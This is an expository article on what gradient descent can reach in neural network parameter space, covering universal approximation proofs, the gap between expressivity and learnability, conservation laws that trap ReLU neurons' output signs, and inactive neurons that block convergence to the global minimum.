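# Gradient descent as a path through parameter space, and what training can reach

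## What the approximation theorem promises and what gradient descent does

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights and biases. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The units are arranged in layers, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Each point in a network's parameter space is one setting of all its weights and biases, so a network with a million of them has a million-dimensional parameter space. Training searches that space for a setting at which the network computes a desired input-output rule, called the target function. The search is nearly always a form of gradient descent, which starts at random weights, then repeatedly measures the error on a set of examples and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers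 the error fastest.

The universal approximation theorem, which several mathematicians proved in different versions around 1990, shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The theorem establishes that a good setting of the parameters exists, but leaves open whether gradient descent will find one.

### The theorem and its proofs

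Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with $n$ inputs and one hidden layer, which compute

$$G(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j \, \sigma(y_j \cdot x + \theta_j).$$

Here $N$ is the number of hidden units, $y_j$ and $\theta_j$ are the weights and bias of unit $j$, $\alpha_j$ is the weight on its output, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. Cybenko assumed that $\sigma$ is continuous and sigmoidal, meaning it tends to 1 for large positive inputs and to 0 for large negative ones. Then for every continuous target $f$ on the unit cube and every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there exist an $N$ and a choice of weights such that $|G(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon$ for every $x$ in the cube.

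$N$ depends on both the target and the tolerance, so a harder target may need a bigger network, and no single size works for all targets. The approximation stays within the tolerance at every point of the cube, including points missing from the training set. Cybenko put no limit on the number of units or on the size of the weights.

Others then widened the class of activation functions. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, allowed any nondecreasing function that rises from 0 to 1, even one with jumps. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, required only that the function be continuous, bounded and nonconstant. He credited the layered architecture itself with making networks potential "universal learning machines", though his proof covers only approximation, not learning. Leshno,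 Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, showed that among piecewise continuous, locally bounded activation functions, the universal ones are exactly those that are not polynomials. Polynomials fail because if $\sigma$ has degree $k$, any weighted sum of its shifted and stretched copies is a polynomial of degree at most $k$, however many units the network has. Biases matter too. With $\sigma = \sin$ and no biases, the network can compute only odd functions, so it cannot approximate the cosine.

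The condition of Leshno and colleagues applies to networks with a single hidden layer. It admits the now common ReLU activation, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a looser condition for a broader family of feedforward networks: they are universal exactly when they contain some nonlinearity that is not affine (a straight line plus a constant). Depth plausibly explains the difference, since a network with a squaring activation can only produce polynomials up to degree two with one hidden layer, but each further layer doubles that limit.

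How does anyone prove such a thing without training a network? Cybenko argued by contradiction. Suppose the networks could not get close to every continuous function. Then the functions within their reach would form a closed subspace smaller than the whole, and the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard tool of functional analysis, supplies a nonzero linear measurement that gives zero on every network. The Riesz representation theorem turns this measurement into an integral against a signed measure $\mu$, a way of spreading positive and negative mass over the cube, so that

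$$\int \sigma(y \cdot x + \theta)\, d\mu(x) = 0 \quad \text{for every } y \text{ and } \theta.$$

As the inner weights grow, the sigmoid approaches a step function, and in the limit $\mu$ must give total mass zero to the part of the cube on one side of any hyperplane. A Fourier argument shows that only $\mu = 0$ satisfies this condition, which contradicts the assumption. The proof therefore shows that good weights exist without constructing them.

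Other proofs do give explicit weights, and these are easier to picture. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the difference between two steep steps, one slightly to the right of the other, forms a bump. Many bumps placed side by side, each scaled by its output weight, trace out the target. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2026) uses ReLU units to build a tent-shaped "hat" function centred at a point $a$. In one dimension the hat is $\max(0, 1 - |x - a|)$, and since $|x - a| = \max(0, x - a) + \max(0, a - x)$, two hidden units suffice. Their input weights are 1 and $-1$, their biases are $-a$ and $a$, both output weights are $-1$, and the output bias is 1. With $d$ inputs, the construction takes $2d$ hidden units. Beshkov claims only that such a network exists, not that gradient descent consistently arrives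 at it.

The network that the theorem guarantees may also need to be very large. Suppose the target's value changes by no more than the largest change in any one coordinate. We can match it within 0.1 by dividing the unit cube into cells 0.2 wide and using a constant value in each. This takes 5 cells for one input and $5^{10}$, nearly ten million, for ten. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", though later work found much better rates for targets with helpful structure.

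Leshno and colleagues wrote that their paper "does not concern learning". Hornik and colleagues went further and concluded that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the input does not determine. This follows from the theorem, but "inadequate learning" covers a very wide range of failures.

### The rungs between existence and training

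The statistician Cosma Shalizi has split up that category in an entry in his online notebooks, *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024). He arranges the possible claims about a class of functions and a target roughly as a ladder:

1. The class contains the target exactly.
2. The class contains functions arbitrarily close to the target.
3. When the target is exactly correct, it alone minimises the expected loss (the average error over the whole population of inputs).
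4. No function in the class attains the minimum, but any sequence whose expected loss approaches the lower limit also approaches the target.
5. With finite data, the functions that minimise the average loss on the data converge on the target as the data grow.
6. Some algorithm delivers estimates that converge on it.
7. Some tractable algorithm does.
8. The particular algorithm that nearly everyone uses, such as gradient descent, does.

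Universal approximation is on the second rung. The fifth rung still assumes that the minimum can be found, and computation enters only from the sixth onwards. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) likewise criticizes the approximation literature because most results show that an accurate network exists but give little information on how to build or train it efficiently.

Part of the gap between what networks can approximate and what training finds has nothing to do with gradient descent. Any training method sees the target at only finitely many points. If two targets differ only by a narrow bump between neighbouring sample points, no algorithm can tell them apart from those samples. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, proved a precise version of this. For certain classes of functions that networks approximate well, no algorithm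 that works from point samples, randomized or not, can match the approximation rates of the best networks. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) extends the analysis and describes the gap as the difference between the approximation that is theoretically possible and what can be computed from the available information. The result limits how fast estimates can improve with more data, but they may still converge.

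### The update rule and where the randomness enters

Suppose there are $m$ training examples, and let $\ell_i(w)$ be the error on example $i$ when the weights and biases are $w$. The loss is the average, $L(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \ell_i(w)$. Gradient descent repeats

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta \, \nabla L(w_k).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ lists the slope of the loss along each weight, and the step size $\eta$ sets how far to move. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, replaces the full average by the average over a random batch $B_k$ of examples:

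$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \frac{\eta}{|B_k|} \sum_{i \in B_k} \nabla \ell_i(w_k).$$

Each rule uses only the slope at the current point. A better setting of the weights far away has no influence on the next step unless the loss happens to slope down towards it from the current weights.

The initialisation supplies $w_0$. The data supply the loss, and with it every slope along the way, while the batch order decides which part of the data acts at which step. Given all three and the step size, the whole sequence of weights, the trajectory, is fixed, and the end point $w_T$ is a definite function of $w_0$, the dataset and the batches $B_0, \dots, B_{T-1}$. But $w_0$ and the batches are random draws, so $w_T$ is a random variable. "What does training produce?" therefore has a probability distribution as its answer, even with the dataset fixed. (How much of the spread survives in the behaviour of large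 models is the subject of a debate on path dependence.)

A generic trajectory starts from an ordinary random initialisation rather than one chosen with the answer in mind. If the weights of a hat are set by hand, running gradient descent leaves the hat in place because the loss is already zero, so this is no evidence about generic trajectories. A result is reachable if training attains it from a stated initialisation, dataset and optimiser, with a stated probability and within a stated number of steps. This definition is a finite version of the top rung of Shalizi's ladder, which concerns the limit of infinite data.

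### One parameter and two valleys

A single parameter $t$ is enough to show most of this. Let the loss be

$$L(t) = (t^2 - 1)^2 + 0.3\,t.$$

The first term makes two equal valleys at $t = -1$ and $t = 1$, and the second lowers the left valley and raises the right one. The slope, $4t^3 - 4t + 0.3$, is zero at the bottom of the left valley ($t \approx -1.04$, loss about $-0.31$), at the bottom of the right valley ($t \approx 0.96$, loss about $0.29$), and at the top of the ridge between them ($t \approx 0.075$). The bottom of the left valley is the global minimum, the setting with the lowest loss.

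A run starts at $t = 0.5$ with step size 0.05. The slope there is $-1.2$, so the first step goes to 0.56. The next steps go to about 0.62 and then to 0.68, and the run settles at 0.96. The better valley is on the other side of the ridge, but the slopes at 0.5, 0.56 and 0.62 don't indicate that it exists. With small steps, every start above about 0.075 ends in the worse valley. If the starting point is uniform on $[-1, 1]$, the probability of ending there is $(1 - 0.075)/2$, or about 46%.

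Different data could reverse the tilt, giving $(t^2 - 1)^2 - 0.3\,t$. This mirrors the landscape, so the ridge moves to $-0.075$ and the better valley is on the right.

| Start | Share of starts | End with tilt $+0.3$ | End with tilt $-0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| below $-0.075$ | 46% | $-1.04$ (better) | $-0.96$ (worse) |
| $-0.075$ to $0.075$ | 8% | $-1.04$ (better) | $1.04$ (better) |
| above $0.075$ | 46% | $0.96$ (worse) | $1.04$ (better) |

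Only about 8% of starting points lead to a different side when the data change. For all the others, the initialisation determines the side, whether or not that side is right for the data.

Near the ridge, the order of the batches can also determine which valley a run reaches, even with the same start and data. Suppose the loss is the average over two examples, with losses $(t^2-1)^2 + 1.3\,t$ and $(t^2-1)^2 - 0.7\,t$, which gives the original loss. A run starts at 0.08 with step size 0.05 and alternates between the examples. If the first example goes first, one pass ends at about 0.072, left of the ridge, and later passes carry the run into the better valley. If the second goes first, the pass ends at about 0.092 and the run goes right.

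The small-step condition matters. From $t = 1.5$, gradient descent with step size 0.01 ends in the right valley. With step size 0.2, its first step jumps across the ridge to $t = -0.06$, and it ends in the left valley.

A grid search does not depend on a starting point. It evaluates the loss at 100 evenly spaced points between $-1.5$ and $1.5$ and keeps the one with the lowest loss, which lies next to $-1.04$. But with $P$ parameters, the same grid needs $100^P$ evaluations. Even the one-dimensional hat, with its seven weights and biases, needs $10^{14}$, which would take about three years at a million evaluations per second. Gradient descent is practical in large networks because it examines only the neighbourhood of one path, which is also why it can miss the better valley near $-1.04$.

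### Impossible, too slow, or improbable

"Training doesn't find it" can mean at least three things, and they call for different remedies.

Gradient descent may be unable to reach some networks from a given start. In the two-valley example, a run from 0.5 begins with a loss of 0.71 and never crosses the ridge, where the loss is 1.01, because small downhill steps don't increase the loss. Hard threshold units, which output 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, are a more extreme case. The theorem of Hornik and colleagues covers them, so networks of such units can approximate every continuous function. But changing a threshold slightly changes no output on the training data, except at isolated points where the output jumps. The slope with respect to the inner weights is therefore zero wherever it exists, and gradient descent never changes those weights. Cybenko already remarked that people used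 discontinuous activations less often because of "the lack of good training algorithms". Only a different start, activation function or optimiser would help here, however many steps the run takes.

A path to a good solution may also exist but take too long to follow. Suppose a single sigmoid unit $\sigma(w) = 1/(1 + e^{-w})$ should output 0, and the loss is $\sigma(w)^2$. At $w = 20$ the output is almost exactly 1 and the slope of the loss is about $4 \times 10^{-9}$. Gradient descent moves $w$ in the right direction, but with step size 0.1 it needs roughly two and a half billion steps to leave the plateau. From $w = 0$ it makes visible progress at once. The steep steps in the constructive proofs have large inner weights and nearly flat stretches on both sides, so a network that is convenient for a proof can lie in a region of parameter space where gradient descent is very slow.

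The remaining case is a good end point that training can reach in reasonable time, but only from a few starts. Hornik and colleagues proved that $n$ hidden units can fit any $n$ points exactly, provided the activation attains 0 and 1. For ten evenly spaced points on a line, nine threshold units and an output bias can do this with one threshold in each gap and each unit's output weight equal to the difference between the neighbouring labels. Suppose instead that the nine thresholds are placed at random between the first point and the last, and gradient descent trains only the output weights and the bias. An exact fit to arbitrary labels then needs a threshold in every gap, because the network gives the same output for two neighbouring points with no threshold between them. The chance of filling every gap is $9!/9^9$, a bit under 0.1%. With 100 random thresholds it is above 99.9%. Nine well-placed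 units are enough for an exact fit to exist, but the extra units make it much more likely that training can reach one from a random start.

A proof of the top rung in a special case relies on something close to this mechanism. In *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate*, Drews and Kohler (2022) studied many small sigmoid networks in parallel, whose outputs are combined in a weighted sum. The inner weights start at random and the output weights start at zero. Full-batch gradient descent, with a penalty on large output weights, then takes many very small steps. They proved that, as the number of examples $n$ grows, the expected squared error tends to zero for every distribution of the data in which the quantity to predict has a finite mean square, and that a single random start suffices. The inner weights hardly move during training. Because there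 are so many subnetworks, random sampling, which can also serve as an alternative to gradient descent, produces some that are already useful, and gradient descent finds suitable output weights for them. Drews and Kohler call this "representation guessing", in contrast to representation learning.

The theorem requires a very large network. With $d$ inputs, each subnetwork needs at least $2d$ units per layer, and the number of subnetworks must grow faster than $n^{2d}$. For ten inputs that is $n^{20}$, and the number of steps must grow faster still, beyond $n^{30}$. *Analysis of the expected $L_2$ error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2023) removes the penalty when the inputs are bounded, and shows that for moderately smooth targets the error shrinks at a rate close to $n^{-1/(1+d)}$. At exactly that rate, halving the error with ten inputs takes about 2,000 times as much data.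 *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) continues the approach, describes it as one in which the relevant inner weights stay close to their starting values, and notes that learning them turned out to be unimportant for these estimates. The theorem does show gradient descent converging on the target, but with an architecture and a training schedule designed for the proof. It is therefore weak evidence about an ordinary network of ordinary size, whose inner weights may have to move a long way.

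All of this concerns reaching a function, which is much easier than reaching particular weights. Swapping the two hidden units of the hat, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. With 100 hidden units there are $100!$ such orderings, about $10^{158}$. ReLU units add a continuum of equivalent settings, since doubling a unit's input weights and bias and halving its output weight leaves the output unchanged. A run that starts from continuous random weights will almost never arrive at one exact setting chosen in advance, but it can still reach the same function. The two-valley loss without its tilt, $(t^2 - 1)^2$, is a one-dimensional example. It is the squared error of the model $f(x) = t^2 x$ on the single example $x = 1$, $y = 1$. Half of all runs end at $t = -1$ rather than $t = 1$, but both compute $f(x) = x$.

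## A two-neuron network that cannot change a sign

A network with two hidden ReLU neurons is small enough to show exactly why some starts fail. It has two inputs, one output and no biases, and it computes

$$f(x) = a_1 \max(0, w_1 \cdot x) + a_2 \max(0, w_2 \cdot x).$$

Let the target function be $-(x_1 + x_2)$, with both inputs between 0 and 1. A two-neuron network can compute this target exactly if one neuron has input weights 1 and 1 and output weight $-1$, and the other has output weight 0. But *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) shows that training from some starting points can never reach such a network. The proof is for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, and uses a quantity that gradient flow keeps constant.

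### The conserved quantity

Rescaling a ReLU neuron's input weights $w$ by some $\alpha > 0$ and its output weight $a$ by $1/\alpha$ doesn't change the network's function, so the loss $L(\alpha w, a/\alpha)$ is the same for every $\alpha$. Its derivative at $\alpha = 1$ must therefore be zero:

$$w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} - a \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 0.$$

Gradient flow moves each weight at a speed equal to minus its slope, so $dw/dt = -\partial L/\partial w$ and $da/dt = -\partial L/\partial a$. It follows that

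$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(|w|^2 - a^2\right) = -2\left(w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} - a \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right) = 0.$$

Each hidden neuron therefore keeps the same value of $c = |w|^2 - a^2$ throughout training, where $|w|^2$ is the sum of its squared input weights and $a$ is its output weight. (With several outputs, $a^2$ becomes the sum of the squared output weights.) Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli first found this law in linear networks. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved that it also holds for ReLU networks, even though the ReLU's slope is undefined at zero, and for networks with many layers.

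Suppose a neuron starts with input weights 0.3 and 0.2 and output weight 0.6. If it is the only neuron, and the loss is the mean squared error over the unit square, the slopes are about 0.808 and 0.802 for the input weights and 0.671 for the output weight. The two products in the first equation are then $0.3 \times 0.808 + 0.2 \times 0.802$ and $0.6 \times 0.671$, and both come to 0.403. The conserved value is $c = 0.09 + 0.04 - 0.36 = -0.23$, so at every later time

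$$a^2 = w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 0.23.$$

The right-hand side is never below 0.23, so the output weight never falls below about 0.48 and stays positive, whatever the data or the loss. It cannot reach zero because the squares of the input weights would then have to add up to $-0.23$. If a neuron instead has input weights 0.6 and 0.2 and output weight 0.3, then $c = 0.31$ and the output weight can change sign, since at $a = 0$ the squares of the input weights only need to add up to 0.31.

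In the borderline case $c = 0$, the two signs meet at the point where all the neuron's weights are zero, but the slopes also vanish there. Boursier and colleagues proved in 2022 that gradient flow keeps the sign in this case as well.

The target is compatible with $c = -0.23$. Input weights of 0.807 each and an output weight of $-1.239$ give that value and compute $-(x_1 + x_2)$ exactly. Nurisso and colleagues showed that rescaling can bring any neuron with nonzero input and output weights to any chosen value of $c$. The obstacle is the shape of the surface on which $c = -0.23$. This surface is a hyperboloid with two separate sheets, one with $a \geq 0.48$ and one with $a \leq -0.48$, and no continuous path on the surface joins them. The paper calls this a topological obstruction.

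Any other conserved quantities of this kind could create further traps. In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) defined a conservation law as a function of the weights that stays constant under gradient flow for every dataset, and developed an algebraic method for counting the independent ones. They found no laws beyond the known ones for two-layer linear networks and several ReLU architectures. Anything else that keeps a run in those networks from its target must therefore depend on the data or the loss.

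### The obstructed start and the free start

Nurisso and colleagues tested the prediction by training the two-neuron network on 8,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the unit square, using 500 steps of gradient descent on mean squared error. They drew each initial weight uniformly between $-\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{2}$, then rescaled each neuron to $c = 0.1$ or $c = -0.1$ and set the signs of the output weights by hand. With a step size of 0.01, $c$ changed by less than 1% during training, so the runs stayed close to gradient flow.

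In the obstructed start, both neurons had $c = -0.1$ and positive output weights. These weights stayed positive, and the network fitted the target poorly. A network with two positive output weights can't produce a negative output, so its best fit is zero everywhere, which leaves a mean squared error of $7/6$. Gradient flow moves the network toward that fit by lowering the input weights until both neurons output almost nothing. In the free start, the second neuron had $c = 0.1$ instead. Its output weight crossed zero and became negative, and the network learned the target.

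This is good evidence for the mechanism but weak evidence of how often it matters, because the experimenters chose the starts with the answer in mind. Under the original random draw, a neuron has negative $c$ with probability $\pi/12$, about 26%, and both neurons are trapped with positive output weights in about 1.7% of starts. Other starts can fail for different reasons. For example, if a free neuron's input weights are both negative, it outputs zero on all of these inputs and receives no gradient.

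### How many separate pieces

With a scalar output and two or more inputs, each trapped neuron has two sheets and each free neuron has one. If $m$ neurons are trapped, the settings with the given values of $c$ therefore form $2^m$ disconnected pieces, one for each combination of signs. Many pieces contain the same functions, because the order of the hidden neurons doesn't matter. If two swapped neurons have different values of $c$, rescaling restores the original values. Only the number of positive signs matters, so there are $m + 1$ distinct cases. For example, the 1,024 pieces for ten trapped neurons reduce to 11 cases.

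This result depends on the output being scalar. Suppose the trapped neuron with input weights 0.3 and 0.2 has two output weights, 0.6 and 0.5, so that $c = 0.13 - 0.61 = -0.48$. The first output weight can pass through zero once the second has grown to at least 0.69. One weight can always compensate for another in this way, so the surface is connected.

Hidden biases count as extra input weights in $c$, and they leave the number of pieces for trapped neurons unchanged. They do affect which targets are out of reach. On the unit square,

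$$-(x_1 + x_2) = -2 + \max(0, 1 - x_1) + \max(0, 1 - x_2),$$

so with hidden biases and an output bias, two positive output weights are enough for this particular target. What remains impossible is any function that isn't convex. Each ReLU neuron computes a convex function of the input, and adding convex functions with positive weights gives another convex function. A one-hidden-layer network whose neurons are all trapped with positive output weights therefore cannot approximate a simple bump, however wide it is. The universal approximation theorem still holds for the architecture, but no longer for the part of parameter space that gradient flow can visit from that start.

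In a more realistic experiment, Nurisso and colleagues trained networks with two to nine hidden neurons on a standard two-class breast-cancer dataset. They varied the number of free neurons from none to all and averaged the test loss over 100 initialisations for each combination. The loss fell as the number of free neurons rose, and it depended on their number rather than their proportion. This fits the idea that a network needs a few neurons that can take whichever sign the task requires. Some of the effect may instead come from differences in learning speed, because a neuron's value of $c$ also determines how large its input weights are relative to its output weight, and that balance affects how fast each layer learns.

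### Whether ordinary initialisation produces trapped neurons

The two most common random initialisations give quite different answers. Kaiming initialisation draws each weight with variance $2/n_{\text{in}}$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of units in the layer that feeds it. Xavier initialisation uses $2/(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$, where $n_{\text{out}}$ is the number of units in the layer it feeds into. For $d$ inputs, $l$ hidden neurons and one output, Nurisso and colleagues derived the chance that at least one neuron starts trapped. Under Kaiming initialisation it is $1 - F_{1,d}(l)^l$, where $F_{1,d}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the F-distribution with 1 and $d$ degrees of freedom. Their formulas give these values:

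| Initialisation | Inputs | 2 hidden neurons | 10 hidden neurons | 100 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiming | 2 | 50% | 60% | 63% |
| Kaiming | 10 | 34% | 10% | 0.02% |
| Xavier | 2 | 57% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Xavier | 10 | 27% | 34% | 72% |

Under Kaiming initialisation with ten inputs, trapped neurons quickly become rare as the hidden layer widens, but the paper states this conclusion too generally. Under Xavier initialisation with a fixed number of inputs, a wider layer is more likely to contain a trapped neuron. The number of inputs affects this chance more than the width does. With 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, the chance is below one in a million under either scheme.

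Trapped neurons also don't necessarily make training fail. In a network with two inputs and 100 hidden neurons, Kaiming initialisation traps about one neuron on average. Xavier initialisation traps about 29, but roughly half of those have negative output weights and half have positive ones. Learning $-(x_1 + x_2)$ requires only one neuron whose output weight is negative or can become negative. The obstruction therefore seems to be a hazard for networks with a handful of neurons, but an unlikely explanation when a wide network fails. It can be avoided by starting every neuron with input weights larger than its output weight.

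### Deeper networks and other architectures

With more than one hidden layer, the balances of different neurons are no longer independent, because a weight between two hidden neurons is an output weight of one and an input weight of the other. In *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026) showed that, for any feed-forward wiring, the learning space can be disconnected only if the network has a bottleneck, meaning a hidden neuron with only one incoming or only one outgoing connection. In a fully connected network with several inputs, several neurons in each hidden layer and a scalar output, the only bottlenecks are in the last hidden layer. The old rule still applies there, so the space is disconnected exactly when one of those neurons has negative $c$.

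Less regular wiring allows a new kind of trap, in which a neuron with positive $c$ still can't change sign. In a toy network with three hidden neurons, all signals reach the output through the last of them. Adding the three balances cancels every weight between hidden neurons, leaving the sum of squared weights from the inputs minus the squared final output weight. If this total is negative, the output weight can never reach zero. The last neuron had $c = 3$, but the total was $\theta^2 - 2$, where $\theta$ was one adjustable starting weight. The target was again $-(x_1 + x_2)$, and training reached it from $\theta = \sqrt{3}$ but not from $\theta = 1$.

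The same paper considers networks in which some hidden neurons are disconnected, with all their connections at zero. These smaller networks would be useful for compression, but gradient flow from an ordinary random start never reaches one in finite time. Adding a penalty on the weights can change this. On the breast-cancer data, a penalty designed for the purpose disconnected about 18 of 20 hidden neurons, and the common L1 penalty, which is based on the absolute size of each weight, had a similar effect, whereas training without a penalty left all 20 active.

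Conservation laws also exist in the architectures behind current image and language models. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, derived them for convolutional residual networks and transformers, and showed that a skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output, leaves the block's laws unchanged. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, gave a complete set of laws for multi-head attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions in a text. These results are not evidence that transformers have trapped signs, because the surface to which a law confines a run can be connected, as with the two-output neuron above.

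Even on a connected surface, a conservation law can determine which of many equally good end points training reaches. Nguyen and Montúfar work through the model $f(x) = uvx$, which conserves $u^2 - v^2$. If the target is $f(x) = x$, every pair with $uv = 1$ is a global minimum. From $u = 2$, $v = 1$, gradient flow can only converge to $u \approx 1.82$, $v \approx 0.55$, because that is the only positive pair with $uv = 1$ and $u^2 - v^2 = 3$. If $u$ and $v$ are replaced with $2 \times 2$ matrices, the laws fix the singular values of both matrices at the end of training but leave a rotation or reflection undetermined.

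### Real optimisers break the law

A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ changes $c$ by

$$\eta^2 \left( \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|^2 - \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right)^2 \right),$$

since the terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel for the same reason as before. For the neuron with $c = -0.23$, the first step of size 0.01 raises $c$ by about 0.00008. With random batches, *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) reports a bound on the accumulated error that grows in proportion to the number of steps when the step size is constant, and stays finite when the step size shrinks like $1/k$ at step $k$. Large steps are another matter, because one of them can carry the output weight straight across the gap between $0.48$ and $-0.48$.

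Nguyen and Montúfar measured the drift in a small six-layer language model that they trained on Shakespeare for 20,000 steps of plain SGD. The law conserves differences between certain quantities, so they tracked the sums of the same quantities as a control. The differences for the query and key weights, which determine how strongly positions attend to one another, drifted much less than the sums. The weights that carry content from one position to another behaved similarly in most layers, but in two layers this held only for the first 5,000 steps. So the law can remain a fair approximation for thousands of steps while a model learns. However, this run used neither weight decay nor the adaptive optimisers that developers usually use to train language models.

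Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so $c$ is no longer constant. If the pull has strength $\lambda$, the derivation above gives $dc/dt = -2\lambda c$, so $c(t) = c(0)\, e^{-2\lambda t}$. A negative $c$ moves towards zero but never reaches it, so the neuron stays trapped under gradient flow. In practice, the gap eventually becomes so narrow that a finite step or the noise from random batches can cross it.

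Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large its slopes have been, which destroys the cancellation. Its first step moves every weight by about the full step size. With step size 0.01, the trapped neuron goes to input weights 0.29 and 0.19 and output weight 0.59, which changes $c$ by 0.0021, about 25 times as much as gradient descent does. But the neuron may still be trapped. If all three weights kept moving at this rate, the input weights would reach 0 and $-0.1$ after 30 steps, while the output weight would still be 0.3. The neuron would then output zero on the whole unit square, and no slope would remain to change its sign.

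## Inactive neurons, and whether wide networks reach the best fit

After about thirty steps of Adam, the trapped neuron above could become inactive, with zero output on every input and no gradient to move it again. A neuron can also start out inactive. Suppose it takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and has input weights $-0.4$ and $-0.7$ and bias $-0.2$. The input to its ReLU is then at most $-0.2$, so the neuron is inactive on the whole unit square. A small change to its input weights or bias leaves its output at zero, and changing its output weight has no effect because that weight multiplies zero.

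*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) uses this fact to prove that, as ReLU networks grow, the probability that training attains the lowest possible loss tends to zero. Other groups had already proved that sufficiently wide networks attain it with high probability. Both results are correct because they make different assumptions about the data.

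### How many neurons start inactive

If the initialisation is symmetric around zero, a neuron's two weights and bias are all negative with probability $1/8$. The chance that none of 100 neurons starts this way is $(7/8)^{100}$, or about 2 in a million. The probability that a neuron starts inactive can be higher than $1/8$, because a strongly negative bias can outweigh a positive weight. If all three numbers come from the same normal distribution, it is about 28%.

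These odds depend heavily on the inputs. If the inputs range from $-1$ to 1 instead, the bias has to outweigh both weights whatever their signs, and the share falls to about 11%. With $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, the share is at least $2^{-(d+1)}$. For an image with 784 pixels, around 392 of a neuron's weights are positive, and a bias about the size of one weight would have to outweigh their sum. Neurons that are inactive on the entire cube therefore hardly ever occur at any practical width. But a neuron that is inactive on all the training images is also stuck, and real images fill very little of the cube, so this bound understates the risk.

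Deep networks can also fail in another way. If every weight and bias of some hidden layer is negative, the whole layer outputs zero, and the network computes a constant function for the rest of training. With two neurons per layer, a layer has six such parameters and starts inactive with probability at least $1/64$, so a network with 100 hidden layers has at least a 79% chance of containing an inactive layer. With ten neurons per layer, the corresponding lower bound is $2^{-110}$ per layer. This is presumably why *Non-convergence of stochastic gradient descent in the training of deep neural networks* (2020), which estimates the probability that an entire network starts inactive, uses networks whose depth grows much faster than their width.

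### Why the best fit needs the inactive neurons

Some inactive neurons would be harmless if the best network had no use for them. Do and colleagues showed that it does, whenever the lowest attainable loss is above zero. Three neurons are enough to build a narrow spike at any single training example. Choose a direction along which no other example lines up with this one, let $s$ be the position along that direction relative to the example, and let $\varepsilon$ be smaller than the distance to the nearest other example. The combination

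$$\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\Big[\max(0, s + \varepsilon) - 2\max(0, s) + \max(0, s - \varepsilon)\Big]$$

equals $\delta$ at the example and zero at all the others. (Do and colleagues use different slopes to the same effect.)

Suppose a network with one hidden layer has three inactive neurons, and the others fit the data as well as they can. If the loss is above zero, the network is wrong on at least one example. Setting the three inactive neurons to produce a spike of the right height at that example corrects its output and leaves the outputs on all other examples unchanged, which lowers the loss. So a network with three inactive neurons and a loss above zero never attains the lowest loss. The same conclusion holds for deeper networks, but it is much harder to prove because the correction has to pass through the later layers.

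Gradient descent cannot make this repair because the slopes for the three neurons' parameters are zero. Neither can any other optimiser that leaves a parameter unchanged as long as all its slopes so far have been zero. Do and colleagues verify that momentum, Nesterov acceleration, Adagrad, RMSprop, Adam and several of Adam's variants have this property. The theorem holds for any step sizes, including negative ones. It shows only that initially inactive neurons stay inactive, not how the active ones change. If each of 100 neurons has a $1/8$ chance of starting inactive, fewer than three do so in about 2 runs out of 10,000. For a fixed number of inputs, this probability shrinks exponentially as the first hidden layer widens. The full theorem also covers networks that grow in depth.

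According to the theorem, the loss stays at least some positive amount above its greatest lower bound throughout the run. The theorem uses this bound because nobody has shown in general that a deep ReLU network has a best setting.

### How far above the lowest loss

That amount may be tiny. In the one-layer argument, one spike corrects the example with the largest squared error. That error is at least as large as the average over the $M$ examples, so correcting it lowers the mean squared error by at least a fraction $1/M$ of its value, which is 0.002% for 50,000 examples. Idle neurons could often be used to reduce the error by more than this, so the true gap may be larger, but the proof guarantees little more.

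When the target is smooth, the gap can matter very little. Suppose a network with one input and one hidden layer should learn $x^2$ between 0 and 1. It computes a function made of straight pieces, and the best fit with $n$ neurons has a mean squared error of about $1/(180n^4)$. With 100 neurons, that is about $5 \times 10^{-11}$. If a quarter of them are inactive, the lowest error the remaining 75 can reach is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. The run is then certain to miss the global minimum, but a fit with about three times the minimum loss would still be accurate enough for nearly any purpose. The theorem does not establish whether training finds the best fit with 75 neurons.

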